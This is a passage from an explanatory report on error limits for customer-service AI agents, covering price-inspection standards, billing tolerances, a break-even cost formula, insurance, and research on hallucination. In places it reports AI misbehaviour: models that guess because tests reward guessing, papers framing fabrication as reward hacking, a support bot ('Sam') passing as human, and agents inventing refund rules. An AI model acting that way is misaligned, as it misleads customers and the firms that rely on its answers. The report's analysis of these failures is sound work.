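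- The summary made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further.
- If everyone had to treat the summaries as unreliable and open every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

A prominent warning would have addressed only the second of these. The third also applies to a shop, because its AI agent saves customers little time if they have to check every answer against the returns page. Air Canada lost its case after also arguing that the customer could have found the right answer by following a link.

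The ruling has limits that the headlines left out. It is a provisional injunction, and the claimants were publishers that the summary had defamed, not users who had relied on it. The judges also left open whether Google might have to check a summary only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not compared the summary with its sources. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in mid-June that Google was set to appeal. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) contrasts the ruling with a Berlin trademark case, decided days later, in which the search provider fared better.

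### Disclosing AI and disclaiming accuracy

Warnings under chat windows often combine two messages that serve different purposes: that the customer is talking to a machine, and that its answers may be false.

Telling customers that they are dealing with AI prevents a separate deception, which Cursor's customers complained about when "Sam" turned out to be a bot. It lets people ask for a human representative, and it may make them more sceptical of an extraordinary offer, such as 80% off. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires this disclosure, and California's AB 1609 also contains a disclosure duty. But a customer who knows that software wrote "You have 30 days" still has no reason to think the correct figure is 14. Google labelled its summary as AI, but the Munich judges found that nothing in it indicated it might be unreliable.

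A general disclaimer of accuracy can satisfy a duty to warn, as in Italy, and can count in the firm's favour where liability depends on reasonable care, as in Hangzhou. It may also protect some new users. But a false answer is still false with a disclaimer, and a firm undermines the disclaimer if it advertises instant, reliable answers. A disclaimer also makes it harder for the firm to argue that a fabrication was an accident, because the firm had told every customer to expect one.

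Specific notices are more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people caught more errors after learning where an AI system tends to fail, and another in which links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations without sources made people trust right and wrong answers alike. A shop could show the relevant returns rule beside each answer about refunds, and a live payment status beside any statement that money is on its way. Fewer customers should then act on a fabrication, but the shop would remain responsible to those who don't look. If the shop knows that its AI agent is unreliable on a subject, having the agent decline the question is safer than adding a warning to its answer.

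## Error limits already used for prices, bills and staff

Some regulators use numerical error limits for what firms tell their customers, though European consumer law has no threshold below which false statements are allowed. The most detailed limit covers prices in American shops. An inspector compares a sample of displayed prices with what the till charges, and the shop passes if at least 98% of the prices match.

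### How inspectors check shop prices

The standard comes from *Examination Procedure for Price Verification* (2026), which NIST, the US federal standards agency, publishes as a model for the states. Not all states have adopted it. The National Conference on Weights and Measures (NCWM), an association of officials, businesses and consumers, started work on the procedure in 1993, when journalists were alleging that checkout scanners overcharged people. It adopted the procedure in 1995.

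An inspector usually checks 100 items in a routine inspection of a larger shop. She divides the shop into areas, such as aisles, and takes a few items from each. To keep the choice close to random, she counts along a shelf and takes the fifth, tenth or fifteenth item, then moves up or down a shelf and counts again. She must not go looking for obvious mistakes. She scans each item at a till or with a hand-held device linked to the shop's live price database, and compares the price charged with the lowest price the shop has "advertised, quoted, posted, or marked".

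To save time, she can begin with 50 items. The shop passes if she finds no more than one error and fails if she finds three. If she finds two, she checks another 50, and the shop fails if she finds one more error. In shops with three tills or fewer, the samples are 25 and 50 items, and the shop fails on a second error. NIST warns that these samples are too small to estimate a shop's overall accuracy. With a single sample of 100, a shop with exactly 2% of its prices wrong would fail about a third of the time, and one with 5% wrong would pass about 12% of the time.

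A mismatch doesn't count if, for example, a label has fallen off the shelf, the shop has corrected a misprinted advertisement with a notice beside the item, or the shop is undercharging deliberately, as when it lowers a price in its database before it changes the label.

Other undercharges count towards the 2%, because they also misstate the price and suggest careless work. But only overcharges can lead to fines. If an inspector finds two overcharges and three undercharges among 100 items, the shop fails with a 5% error rate but faces only milder measures, such as a warning or more frequent inspections. A shop with three overcharges and no undercharges has a lower error rate, 3%, but can be fined.

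Once there are at least ten errors, inspectors also compare the number of overcharges with the number of undercharges. Random mistakes should be split about equally between the two, so a ratio of two to one may point to a systematic problem. A shop with ten errors in 1,000 items, nine of them overcharges, is 99% accurate, but NIST still regards its pricing practices as poor. A firm could use the same test on its AI agent by comparing wrongful refusals of refunds with wrongful promises of them. The firm would need a random sample of conversations, since customers who are wrongly refused seldom complain.

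If a shop fails an inspection but its overcharges don't outnumber its undercharges, it first gets a notice and more frequent inspections. The inspector should return within 30 business days, and a second failure brings a warning. After a third failure, the authorities should take stronger measures, including fines and prosecution. The shop returns to the normal schedule only after it passes two inspections in a row.

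### Results in 1996 and 2024

The FTC's *Price Check* (1996), a joint study with NIST and several states, explains why the standard isn't 100%. A typical food, drug or discount shop stocked 10,000 to 40,000 items and might change hundreds of prices a week, so some errors were inevitable. The 98% figure probably reflects what well-run shops could manage. Pennsylvania's food retailers set up a voluntary certification scheme in 1991 that required 98% accuracy on 200 items, and average accuracy under the scheme reached 98.55% in 1995.

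Most shops were not yet that accurate. Inspectors in seven states visited 294 shops between late 1994 and mid-1996 and found that 4.82% of prices were wrong, with 2.24% too high and 2.58% too low. (The number of items is 17,928 in the study's summary but 17,298 in its tables, and only the lower figure fits the percentages.) NCWM (2024) repeated the study on a much larger scale in January and February 2024, with inspectors from 26 states.

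| | 1994–96 study | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 294 | 7,462 |
| Prices checked | 17,298 | 419,237 |
| Wrong prices | 4.82% | About 2.3% |
| Inspections that met the 98% standard | 45% | 77% |

The 2.3% is an average of the survey's rates for different types of shop, weighted by the number of items checked. Convenience stores had the highest error rate, at 4.9%, and warehouse clubs the lowest, at 0.9%. The error rate seems to have halved since the 1990s, though the two studies covered different states and mixes of shops. If inspectors had ignored undercharges, 88% of the 2024 inspections would have met the standard.

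Even so, almost a quarter of the shops failed a standard that was nearly thirty years old. Louisiana had the best results. It has about 40 inspectors, who visit some 7,000 shops every year, and it fines repeat offenders. NCWM credits regular inspection for the state's accuracy. One state's record can't prove that, but a limit plausibly does little good if nobody checks whether shops meet it.

### Liability for a single overcharge

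A shop that passes an inspection can still be liable for a single overcharge. As NCWM points out, advertising an inaccurate price is unlawful in all 50 states. Under the NIST procedure, a shop that scores 98% or more still gets a notice about any violations and must correct the errors at once or stop selling the items. Officials should also act on large individual errors and on overcharges they confirm after a complaint, "independently from any sample". In the 2024 survey, inspectors found at least one wrong price in 1,508 of the 5,751 inspections that shops passed.

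Some states also make shops pay the customers they overcharge. Under the Michigan law that the FTC described in 1996, a shop owed an overcharged customer ten times the difference, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $5. Under a 1994 settlement in California, a discount chain paid $985,000 in penalties and costs, and had to take $3 off any item it overcharged for or give the item away if it cost less than $3.

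American officials therefore use the 98% standard to decide whom to inspect again and whom to fine, but errors in the other 2% are still unlawful. European authorities likewise can't declare any rate of misleading answers lawful. Strict law alone doesn't explain why no regulator is known to have published a limit for chatbots, because American officials use one for prices under a law that is also strict about each error.

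### Telephone and internet bills in Britain

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sets much tighter limits for bills. It requires every provider to bill accurately. Providers with a relevant turnover above £55 million must also get independent assessors to approve their billing systems, according to Ofcom's *Metering and billing* (2023). The technical standard for approval contains what Ofcom has called "maximum error rates ('tolerance limits')".

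The charge for a call must be within 0.1p or 0.01% of the correct amount, whichever allows the larger error. The recorded length must be within one second or 0.01%, whichever is larger. The number of calls and other chargeable uses must be right to within one in 25,000, and the number of regular charges, such as line rental, to within one in 10,000. Providers measure their performance over a rolling 12 months.

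These limits don't excuse individual errors either. Ofcom requires a provider that discovers an overcharge to take "appropriate and proportionate corrective action", find the cause and, where practicable, correct every other affected bill. If a serious failure leaves the provider unable to work out which customers overpaid, it must give up the gain by donating the same amount to charity or adjusting its tariffs.

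Ofcom justifies the scheme on the grounds that consumers can't reasonably be expected to check all their charges. But a warning under a chat window works only if customers do check what the firm tells them.

The British limit of one in 25,000 and the shop limit of one in 50 cover different things, so the ratio of 500 between them doesn't measure exactly how much stricter the British rule is. Much of the difference probably arises because software records calls and calculates their price, while shops rely on employees to change paper labels. An AI agent whose software inserts prices directly from the firm's database is more like a billing system, so a firm could reasonably hold it to a far tighter limit than 2%.

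### How often staff give wrong answers

Firms often defend an AI agent's error rate by pointing out that people make mistakes too. The comparison is fair if they know how many, but good figures are scarce. The FTC cites studies in which cashiers who typed prices by hand got 4.4% to 16% of them wrong. It concluded that scanners usually make fewer errors, although complaints about scanners led to the 98% standard.

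Explaining a policy is much harder than typing a price. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, placed 420 test calls to the public helpline of Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people. Representatives answered 61% of the calls accurately and 29% inaccurately, and the other 10% got no answer. Medicare's rules are complicated and the auditors chose the questions, so a shop's staff would probably do better on questions about returns.

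The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, later set a pass mark for the private insurers that offer Medicare plans. Its *Call Center Monitoring* (2016) describes how a contractor phoned insurers' lines for prospective members, in several languages, and asked three questions about Medicare or the plan. An insurer passed if its representatives answered at least 75% of the questions accurately, with an adjustment for the margin of error. A first failure brought a notice, and repeated failures in later years could bring a warning letter and eventually a corrective action plan.

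The 75% pass mark meant that the agency would accept up to a quarter of answers being wrong before it acted, not that a quarter actually were. The mark is surprisingly low next to the 98% for prices, since a wrong answer about health insurance can cost a customer far more than a mispriced item in a shop. The agency may have based it on performance like that of 2004, or allowed for the difficulty of the questions and the use of interpreters.

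The scheme also shows how a test can affect the answers. In the 2022 round, each question had a seven-minute limit. In *2022 Part C and Part D Call Center Monitoring*, Chavez-Valdez (2021) therefore recommended that representatives "speak at a high level first" and give more detail if the caller asks. This is sensible advice for passing the test, but a real customer may not know which detail to ask for. A representative who confirms that the plan covers a drug but doesn't mention that it needs prior approval has made a misleading omission. Insurers also have less reason to improve their accuracy than their access to interpreters. The interpreting company LanguageLine notes that, of the two, only interpreter access counts towards the star ratings that bring insurers bonus payments.

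A firm comparing its AI agent with its representatives would have to measure both on the same questions. Representatives usually get the cases that the AI agent couldn't handle, so a simple comparison of error rates makes the AI agent look better than it is.

### Whether people accept fewer errors from AI

There is some evidence that people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of employees in a Copenhagen radiology department after an AI system had misclassified a patient's knee X-ray. On average, they would accept an error rate of 11.3% from a human but only 6.8% from AI. Earlier experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasting mistakes became less willing to rely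 on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

Neither study involved shop customers, and hospital staff judging a system that does part of their own work are an unusual group. Customers may also care more about how easily they can get a mistake corrected than about who made it.

Even if customers prefer the stricter standard, it is not obvious that a firm should adopt it. Suppose representatives misinform 5% of customers about returns and an AI agent would misinform 3%. A firm that keeps using representatives until the AI agent reaches 2% misinforms more customers than it needs to. The best argument for a stricter limit is that one fault in an AI agent can produce the same false answer in thousands of conversations, while a representative who misunderstands a rule misinforms only his own callers. But this is mostly an argument for finding faults quickly, because the 3%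 already includes the repeated errors.

### Which chatbot statements could have a limit

Price inspections are practical because the right answer is known, an inspector can check an item in seconds, and most errors cost customers small and fairly similar amounts. Some of what an AI agent tells customers meets these conditions and some does not:

| Statement | Is there a known right answer? | Is it cheap to check? | Are the losses small and similar? |
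|---|---|---|---|
| The price of a listed product | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| The standard return period | Yes | Yes | For goods of similar price |
| "Your refund has been sent" | Yes | For the firm, but not for an outsider | For refunds of similar size |
| Whether a damaged machine qualifies for a refund | Sometimes | No, someone has to study the case | For goods of similar price |
| Whether insurance covers an unusual operation | Often disputed | No, it takes an expert | No |

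An inspector could test the first two much as she tests shelf prices now. She would pick 100 products at random, ask the AI agent for each price in an ordinary customer's words, and compare the answers with the checkout prices. The existing procedure may already cover some of these errors, because it measures an overcharge against the lowest price "advertised, quoted, posted, or marked". If an AI agent tells a customer that a kettle costs $39 and the till charges $45, the shop has arguably charged more than it quoted. But NIST wrote the definition with shops and tills in mind, and a court might not apply it to an AI agent's answers.

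Checking an AI agent would take more work than checking shelf prices. A shelf label shows every shopper the same price until somebody changes it, but an AI agent's answers vary, so the inspector would have to ask each question several times and in different words. Software could do most of this cheaply for questions about prices and return periods, but a person would still have to decide which questions are fair.

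A regulator could not simply copy the 2% either, because it is a rate per item. At that rate, a customer who buys 30 different items has up to a 45% chance of getting at least one wrong price, so allowing errors in only 2% of conversations would be much stricter. For an AI agent that quotes one price per conversation, the two limits would be about the same.

The price standard counts every error equally, whether it is five cents or five dollars. This did little harm in the 1990s study, where the average overcharge was $3.02. But an AI agent's false statements could cost a customer anything from a few cents to the price of an operation that insurance doesn't cover. A regulator could set a limit for errors about prices and return periods in the lower severity classes, and require firms to investigate each serious error, as American officials already do with large overcharges.

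An error rate would be much less meaningful for advice on unusual cases. Two experts may disagree about whether a policy covers an operation, so the number of errors counted would depend partly on which expert the regulator hired. The Medicare test calls avoid this problem by asking questions the agency can already answer, so they can't show how well representatives handle unusual problems. A regulator could more usefully require an AI agent to decline such questions or pass them to a representative, which an inspector can check without knowing the right answer.

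The practical obstacles explain why there is no single limit for everything a chatbot tells customers, but they do not explain why there is none for prices. That may be partly because the technology is young. The first checkout scanner went into an Ohio supermarket in 1974, and the officials who inspect shop prices had no common standard for scanner errors until 1995.

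## Working out a limit from the costs of error

A firm can work out a limit from what errors cost, rather than copy a figure such as the 98% standard for shop prices. It does this by comparing its AI agent with the representatives who would otherwise answer the same questions.

### The break-even error rate

The comparison needs five numbers:

- *p*, the share of the AI agent's answers that are false
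- *q*, the same share for representatives
- *L*, the average loss from one false answer
- *a*, the cost of an answer from the AI agent
- *h*, the cost of an answer from a representative

With errors included, an answer costs *a* + *pL* on average from the AI agent and *h* + *qL* from a representative. The AI agent is worth using when the first sum is lower than the second, which rearranges to:

*p* < *q* + (*h* − *a*)/*L*

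Here *p* includes every false answer, because an outdated price costs the customer as much as an invented one. The limit for fabrications is therefore the overall limit minus the rate of other errors. *L* is the average cost across everyone who receives a false answer, including people who ignore it. If a wrong refund rule costs each customer who acts on it $400, and a quarter of those who receive it do, *L* is $100.

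Suppose an answer costs $0.50 from the AI agent and $6 from a representative, so each AI answer saves $5.50. If *L*, the loss from one false answer, is $100, the AI agent can be wrong 5.5 percentage points more often than representatives before its errors cancel the saving. If *L* is $2,000, the margin is 0.275 points, or about one extra false answer in 364. If representatives are wrong 5% of the time, the limits for the AI agent are 10.5% and 5.275%.

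The formula fails for trivial questions. If *L* is below $5.50, the margin is more than 100 points, so an AI agent that was always wrong would pass. But the customer still needs the answer and will probably ask again, so *L* should include at least the cost of a second answer and the customer's wasted time.

A firm that applies one limit to all its questions may save less than it could. Suppose *L* is $20 for 90 questions in every 100 and $2,000 for the other ten, and the AI agent's error rate is two percentage points higher than representatives' on both kinds. The average *L* is $218, which gives a margin of about 2.5 points, so the AI agent passes. Using it for everything saves $114 per 100 questions. But it saves $459 on the $20 questions and loses $345 on the $2,000 questions, so the firm would save about four times as much by leaving those ten to representatives. If the AI agent's error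 rate were three points higher than representatives', it would fail the overall test, and the firm would give up $441 that it could have saved on the $20 questions.

Setting a separate limit for each severity class avoids most of this problem, but the class for serious errors is still too wide for a single limit. It starts at errors costing $50, where the margin is 11 points, and includes errors costing $2,000, where the margin is 0.275 points.

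### What the firm pays and what customers lose

The *L* in these sums is the whole loss, whoever bears it. A firm that looks only at its own accounts will use a smaller figure. If one misled customer in ten complains, and the firm compensates those who do, an average false answer costs it *L*/10. The margin above the human error rate is then ten times as wide:

| Average loss from a false answer | Margin if the firm counts the whole loss | Margin if it counts a tenth |
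|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5.5 points | 55 points |
| $500 | 1.1 points | 11 points |
| $2,000 | 0.275 points | 2.75 points |

The tenfold increase applies only to the margin. If representatives are wrong 5% of the time, the limit for the $2,000 questions rises from 5.275% to 7.75%, which allows nearly 25,000 more false answers per million such conversations.

Wrongful refusals are worse still, because the firm profits from them. If a shop wrongly refuses $100 refunds and 5% of those customers come back and get their money, the shop gains an average of $95 per refusal compared with answering correctly. Its private *L* is negative, so the formula gives no upper limit. Only lost business, legal costs and fines offset this gain.

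Counting everyone's costs can also loosen the limit. If a customer has to wait 20 minutes for a representative and values her time at $15 an hour, the representative's answer costs $5 more than the firm's books show, so the margin for a $100 error rises from 5.5 percentage points to 10.5. A regulator who ignored waiting times would set the limit lower than is best for customers.

American negligence law has a formula for weighing such costs. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank with its cargo while the man in charge was ashore. Judge Learned Hand held the barge's owner partly to blame, reasoning that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the injury (*L*), or *B* < *PL*.

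Suppose an extra check costs 10 cents per answer and cuts false answers about refunds from 1% to 0.4%. If *L* is $100, the check prevents 60 cents of loss per answer, and a firm that skips it is careless by Hand's test. If *L* is $2, the check prevents 1.2 cents of loss, and the firm can reasonably do without it. Hand's *L* counts the whole loss, no matter who bears it. A firm that counted only a tenth of the $100 would put the benefit at 6 cents and wrongly skip the check.

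A firm can therefore be negligent even when its AI agent is well within the break-even limit, if a cheap precaution would have prevented the error. Judges seldom have the numbers to do this arithmetic, but a firm that has done it can explain its choices where the legal test is reasonable care, as in Moffatt's case. Under consumer laws that make each misleading answer a breach, the firm can't use the calculation to excuse the answer, though it may help with a due diligence defence or a smaller fine.

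One purpose of fines is to make a firm pay for losses that customers don't complain about. Suppose an AI agent costs 10,000 customers $100 each, a total of $1 million, and the firm refunds only the 1,000 who complain, so it pays $100,000. A fine of $900,000 would cover the rest if the regulator caught every such firm. If it catches one in four, the fine must be $3.6 million for a firm's expected payments to equal the full loss. The starting points that CMS describes for British fines are based on turnover rather than customer losses, so they may be too high or too low for this purpose.

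### Why language models guess

A firm could apply the limit to each answer if its AI agent declined to answer whenever the chance of error was too high. Language models don't do this reliably. The best-known explanation is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper traces the problem to two stages of a model's development.

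Kalai and colleagues show that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. A model gives each statement a probability, so a researcher can sort statements with it by treating the likely ones as true and the unlikely ones as false. Under certain conditions, the share of the model's written statements that are false is at least about twice the share of statements it sorts wrongly. The main conditions are that false statements far outnumber true ones and that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text.

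A model has trouble telling true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

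A small shop's return period is a similar kind of fact. Nothing else about the shop indicates whether the period is 14 days or 30, and the training text may state it only once or not at all.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark each answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Developers choose between models partly on these scores, which favour models that guess.

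The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence the examiner wants. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score from answering is:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*, so a model maximizing its score should answer only when its confidence is above *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for *t* = 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 points for 75%.) At 80% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.2 points under the 3-point penalty and −1 point under the 9-point penalty.

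Kalai and colleagues considered it impractical to base the penalty on real harm, because harm differs with the problem, the application and the users. For a general test that is true. A shop, however, knows its application and can estimate its costs. The break-even formula gives it a threshold directly, since the AI agent should answer a question itself only if:

*c* > 1 − *q* − (*h* − *a*)/*L*

With the earlier costs and representatives who are wrong 5% of the time, the confidence threshold is 89.5% for a $100 question (a penalty of roughly 8.5 points) and about 94.7% for a $2,000 one (roughly 18 points). An AI agent that followed the rule would be wrong less often than the break-even limit allows, because it would answer only when its confidence reached the threshold, and for most answers its confidence would be higher.

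Even when a model can search the firm's documents, marking its answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A shop can accidentally create the same incentive by paying its supplier based on how many questions the AI agent closes without a representative.

### Whether models respond to a penalty

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) object to the theory in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that fabrication comes from the design of language models and that no incentive can remove it. In their view, a model only continues a text, and "I don't know" is one more continuation, so the model never chooses between guessing and abstaining. They recommend an outside program that checks each claim against a database and blocks the answer if the claim isn't there. They report that such a program prevented every false answer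 in their experiments.

This is good advice for a shop with a price list, but it doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who describe an error-free system that uses a database and a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The stronger claim is that incentives can't affect the underlying cause, but it matters more to a firm whether they reduce false answers, and there is evidence that they do. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

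A different criticism, made in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), is that the theory names two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, without separating them by experiment. The paper tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The distinction affects what a firm should buy, because better documents help with missing knowledge, while a different model or different training helps with guessing.

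*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the theory, reports a test of four leading models from late 2025. The models received 4,326 short factual questions, each with a stated credit for abstaining. This credit creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, as it should under a 3-point penalty. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but not nearly enough. With credits of 75% and 90%, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

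Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, this lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution. When the question offered half credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer, the precaution raised the model's score on the penalty scale from 0.46 to 0.55.

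Writing "answer only if you are 95% sure" in the instructions for a shop's AI agent may not have the same effect, because the option to abstain can influence a model far more than the stated number does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports tests of 12 versions of small open models, at different stages of training, on general-knowledge questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered the abstention rate, by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

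Larger models may do better, as the four in the earlier test did to some extent. But a high abstention rate alone doesn't prove that an AI agent is following the firm's limit, because the agent may be declining the wrong questions.

Moon also had software, rather than the model itself, compare the model's estimated chance of being right with *t*. This guarantees that raising the threshold never leads to more answers. But when he adjusted the estimates on one set of questions and applied them to another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than just offering the model the words "I abstain". A shop using such estimates would have to adjust them on its own customers' questions.

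Training seems to work better than instructions. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found why an earlier attempt to train one model for many penalties had failed. The training software compared several answers to the same question and divided their scores by the spread of those scores. If a group contained only right and wrong answers, this division gave a 9-point penalty the same effect as a 1-point one. The researchers removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on.

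When they raised their small model's target from 10% to 90%, it abstained on 49% of questions instead of 19%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. Setting the target gave them real control over the model, but accuracy was still nine points too low. A firm that set a 90% target and assumed the model met it would get almost twice as many false answers as it expected.

### One false policy, thousands of customers

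The break-even formula uses averages, so it treats a hundred unrelated mistakes the same as one mistake repeated a hundred times. Consider two shops that each answer 10,000 refund questions a month, with *L* at $100 and a long-run error rate of 1%. In the first shop, errors are independent, so it gives about 100 false answers a month, rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130, and loses close to $10,000 every month. The second shop makes no errors in 99 months out of 100 on average, but in the other month a fault makes every refund answer false. Its average loss is also $10,000 a month, but it loses the full $1 million in the month of the fault.

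AI agents often resemble the second shop more than human representatives do. They all run on the same model and search the same documents, so a missing passage can lead them to give everyone who asks the same invented rule, as apparently happened at Cursor. Representatives who all read the same outdated page can also share a mistake, but one of them may notice it.

A $1 million loss could close a small shop that could easily absorb losses of $10,000 a month. But a repeated error is easier to find and correct, because the firm can search its records for everyone who received that answer. The loss depends mostly on how fast the firm stops the error. At 10,000 questions a month, an error that lasts a day costs about $33,000.

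A firm therefore needs a second limit, on how many customers may receive the same false answer before somebody corrects it. If the firm can afford to lose $50,000 on one fault and *L* is $100, the limit is 500 customers. The second shop would reach that limit in a day and a half, so a monthly review of conversations would be far too slow.

### What insurers will cover

A firm can also pay an insurer to take on the rare large loss. The premium then adds to *a*, the cost of an AI answer. If a policy costs $50,000 a year and the AI agent gives a million answers in that time, *a* rises by five cents, which barely changes the break-even limit. Finding a policy that covers the relevant errors is difficult.

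In April 2025 Armilla (2025) announced a policy for liability caused by AI that underperforms, including through hallucinations. Armilla is a start-up that sells insurance on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, including Chaucer. The policy pays legal costs and damages if a customer or another third party sues. It was partly a response to what the industry calls "silent AI" cover, where an ordinary policy doesn't mention AI and it is unclear whether it would pay.

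The policy pays only if the AI performs worse than the insurer initially expected, so a single false answer is not enough, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article reprinted by Armilla. In Armilla's example, a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Over 100,000 answers, the firm using the chatbot would bear the first 5,000 errors as a normal business expense, and the policy would cover claims arising from a rise to 15,000.

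This works like a performance guarantee tied to an accuracy level, and it comes closer to a numerical limit for chatbot errors than anything a regulator is known to have published. But the number is one system's baseline and doesn't establish what accuracy is good enough. An AI agent that started at 85% and stayed there would never trigger a payment, although Chaucer says it won't insure systems it considers too prone to breakdown. The guarantee also depends on a test that both sides accept.

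Armilla said the policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. One false reply could not have shown that. The policy also covers only court claims, and few people sue over $100, so customers would bear most of the loss from ordinary false answers.

Older policies may pay very little. A broker quoted in the same article said a general technology policy covering up to $5 million might pay no more than $25,000 for losses related to AI. In the example of the two shops, that would cover a fortieth of the losses in the bad month.

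Since January 2026, many American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from their policies altogether, using optional exclusions written by Verisk, whose standard wording much of the industry uses. Verisk wrote them because insurers had asked for them, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. By September they were on thousands of policies, judging by the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

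These exclusions matter less for customer service than they may seem to. They apply to general liability insurance and, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A customer who loses money because of an invented refund rule has suffered none of these, so a general liability policy would probably not have paid even without the exclusions. The exclusions could apply if an AI agent gave a false answer about allergens and somebody fell ill.

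The more relevant cover is errors and omissions insurance, which pays when a firm's mistakes cost somebody else money. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for this cover. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, explain that such a clause removes any claim involving the use, development or deployment of AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through both kinds of policy and that most businesses had not checked theirs. British insurers seem more willing to cover AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes some of them adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

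One useful effect of insurance exclusions is that a firm without cover has to count the losses from its errors itself. A fully insured firm may take less care because somebody else pays for them. But even a firm without cover doesn't have to count the losses of customers who never complain.

Insurers also worry that many clients could have the same fault at once, since thousands of firms use models from a handful of developers. An update that made one of those models guess more often could raise error rates at every firm using it in the same week. Testudo, a start-up that took part in a Lloyd's programme for new companies, told S&P Global that it bases its quotes partly on which developer's model the client uses.

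### Whether a true answer should have a price

Some people will object to the whole calculation because a customer has a right to a true answer about her refund, and the formula sets her loss against savings that go to somebody else. If an AI agent wrongly tells her that she can't return a $400 coffee machine, it doesn't help her that the firm saved $5.50 on each of a thousand other customers. She never agreed to bear the cost of cheaper service. The European court in the UPC case didn't consider what it would have cost the company to get its dates right.

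Part of the reply is that nobody can offer a fabrication rate of zero. Representatives make mistakes too, and a firm that answered no questions would leave customers unaware of their rights. Every budget for training or checking also implies a price for a false answer, whether or not anyone calculates it. A firm that turns down the 10-cent check described earlier, which prevents six false answers in a thousand, has valued preventing a false answer at less than $17. If the firm writes that figure down, a regulator or a customer can at least dispute it.

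The better part of the reply is that the limit determines how much the firm spends on prevention, not what it owes a customer it has misled. Likewise, a shop that passes an American price inspection must still correct its overcharges. But this answers the objection only if the firm pays what it owes. It would have to use the whole of *L* in its calculation, search its records for customers who received a false answer, and compensate those who never complained. The coffee machine's owner would then get her $400 back, and the firm would no longer save money at her expense. A firm that sets its limit from complaints alone can't make this argument.

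The objection seems right when an error could cause harm that money can't repair, as with questions about allergens or urgent medical cover. The firm should then leave its savings out of the calculation. The term (*h* − *a*)/*L* disappears, and the AI agent may answer only if it is wrong no more often than the representatives it replaces.

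## Tying answers to company records

A firm whose AI agent exceeds its error limit can let it answer fewer questions or make its answers more reliable. Grounding makes answers more reliable by having the agent answer from the firm's own documents and records, and checking that it did. In the loosest method, the firm gives the language model the returns policy and lets it write the answer. In the strictest, ordinary software decides what the customer gets, and the model does little more than work out what the customer is asking for.

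Take the customer with the opened coffee machine again. She wants her $400 back in cash, but the right answer is store credit.

### Retrieving the policy before answering

If the search for relevant passages, called retrieval, finds both the 30-day rule and the exception for opened boxes, the model will probably offer store credit.

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), do Rosario, Younes and Pires measured how much tying answers to documents helps. They asked three commercial retrieval products and a language model without documents the same 1,000 short factual questions, repeating each question three times. The model alone was wrong about 56% of the time, and the three products were wrong 2–3% of the time. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products, but they published their logs, and their product did not come first.

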